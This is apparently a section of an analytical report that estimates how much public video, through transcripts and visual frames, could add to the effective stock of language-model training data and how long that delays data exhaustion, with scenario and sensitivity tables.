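V is the amount of public video in seconds, and a is the share the developer can use. The spoken words count as w = 1.5 text tokens a second, assuming three tokens a second of speech and someone talking half the time. The pictures count as p tokens a second, of which a share τ carries over to language. The yields for words and pictures are y_w and y_p, and the multipliers for repeating them are 4 and 2.

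| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public video (trillion seconds) | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| Share the developer can use | 1% | 55% | 100% |
| Yield for words | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Yield for pictures | 2% | 7% | 24% |
| Text tokens per second for the pictures | 2 | 22 | 290 |
| Share of that value that transfers to language | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Added effective stock | 0.06T | 18T | 4,250T |
| Delay | 2 hours | 27 days | 3.4 years |

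Each delay depends on the size of the added stock relative to 300T tokens of text, and assumes that data use grows 2.24-fold a year. The low case is for a company other than Google that uses only videos whose owners permit it, and assumes that 1% of owners do. The middle case is close to Google's position, since YouTube holds a little over half of the 17 trillion seconds of video. The high case holds only if courts allow every download and a language model learns as much from a still frame as from 290 tokens of prose.

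The 25% transfer in the middle case is a guess, and probably a generous one given the experiments so far. With no transfer, the middle case falls from 27 days to 17, and all the remaining benefit comes from transcripts.

The middle case is far below Epoch AI's estimate of 440T for visual data, which falls to 220T without images. Epoch AI's yield and repetition factors cancel out, but the middle case's yield of 7% and multiplier of two reduce 220T to 31T. A transfer of 25% reduces this to about 8T, or 7T for YouTube's share in the middle case. The words add 11T. Public images and separate audio would add about two days to the middle case and a week or two to the high case.

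A stock of 300T text tokens supports a compute-optimal training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The middle case raises that limit by 13%, and the high case raises it about 230-fold, to 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Which factor matters most

The last column shows how much each factor affects the result. It starts from the high case and reduces only that factor to its low value.

| Factor changed | Middle case, factor low | Middle case, factor high | High case, factor low |
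|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of video | 16 days | 47 days | 2.2 years |
| Share the developer can use | Half a day | 48 days | 2 months |
| Yield | 11 days | 66 days | 1 year |
| Tokens per second for the pictures | 18 days | 137 days | 4 months |
| Transfer to language | 17 days | 57 days | 3 months |

Changing the conversion rate could lengthen the delay the most. Raising it from 22 to 290 tokens a second extends the middle case from 27 days to four and a half months. Limited access could shorten the delay the most, because a company that can use only 1% of public video gains just half a day. The amount of video that exists matters less than either, although researchers have worked hardest to measure it.

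A delay of years requires several favourable assumptions to hold at once. Changing any one assumption does not raise the middle case above five months, and either restricting access or removing transfer cuts the high case to two or three months. Treating 3.4 years as one end of a range of about equally likely values would therefore be misleading.

Video adds more time if the text stock is small, because it increases the stock by a larger proportion. If the effective stock is 100T tokens, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the added time is 77 days in the middle case and 4.7 years in the high case. At 1,000T, it is 8 days and 2.1 years. Faster growth in data use also shortens the added time. If datasets keep growing 2.7-fold a year, it falls to 22 days in the middle case and 2.7 years in the high case.
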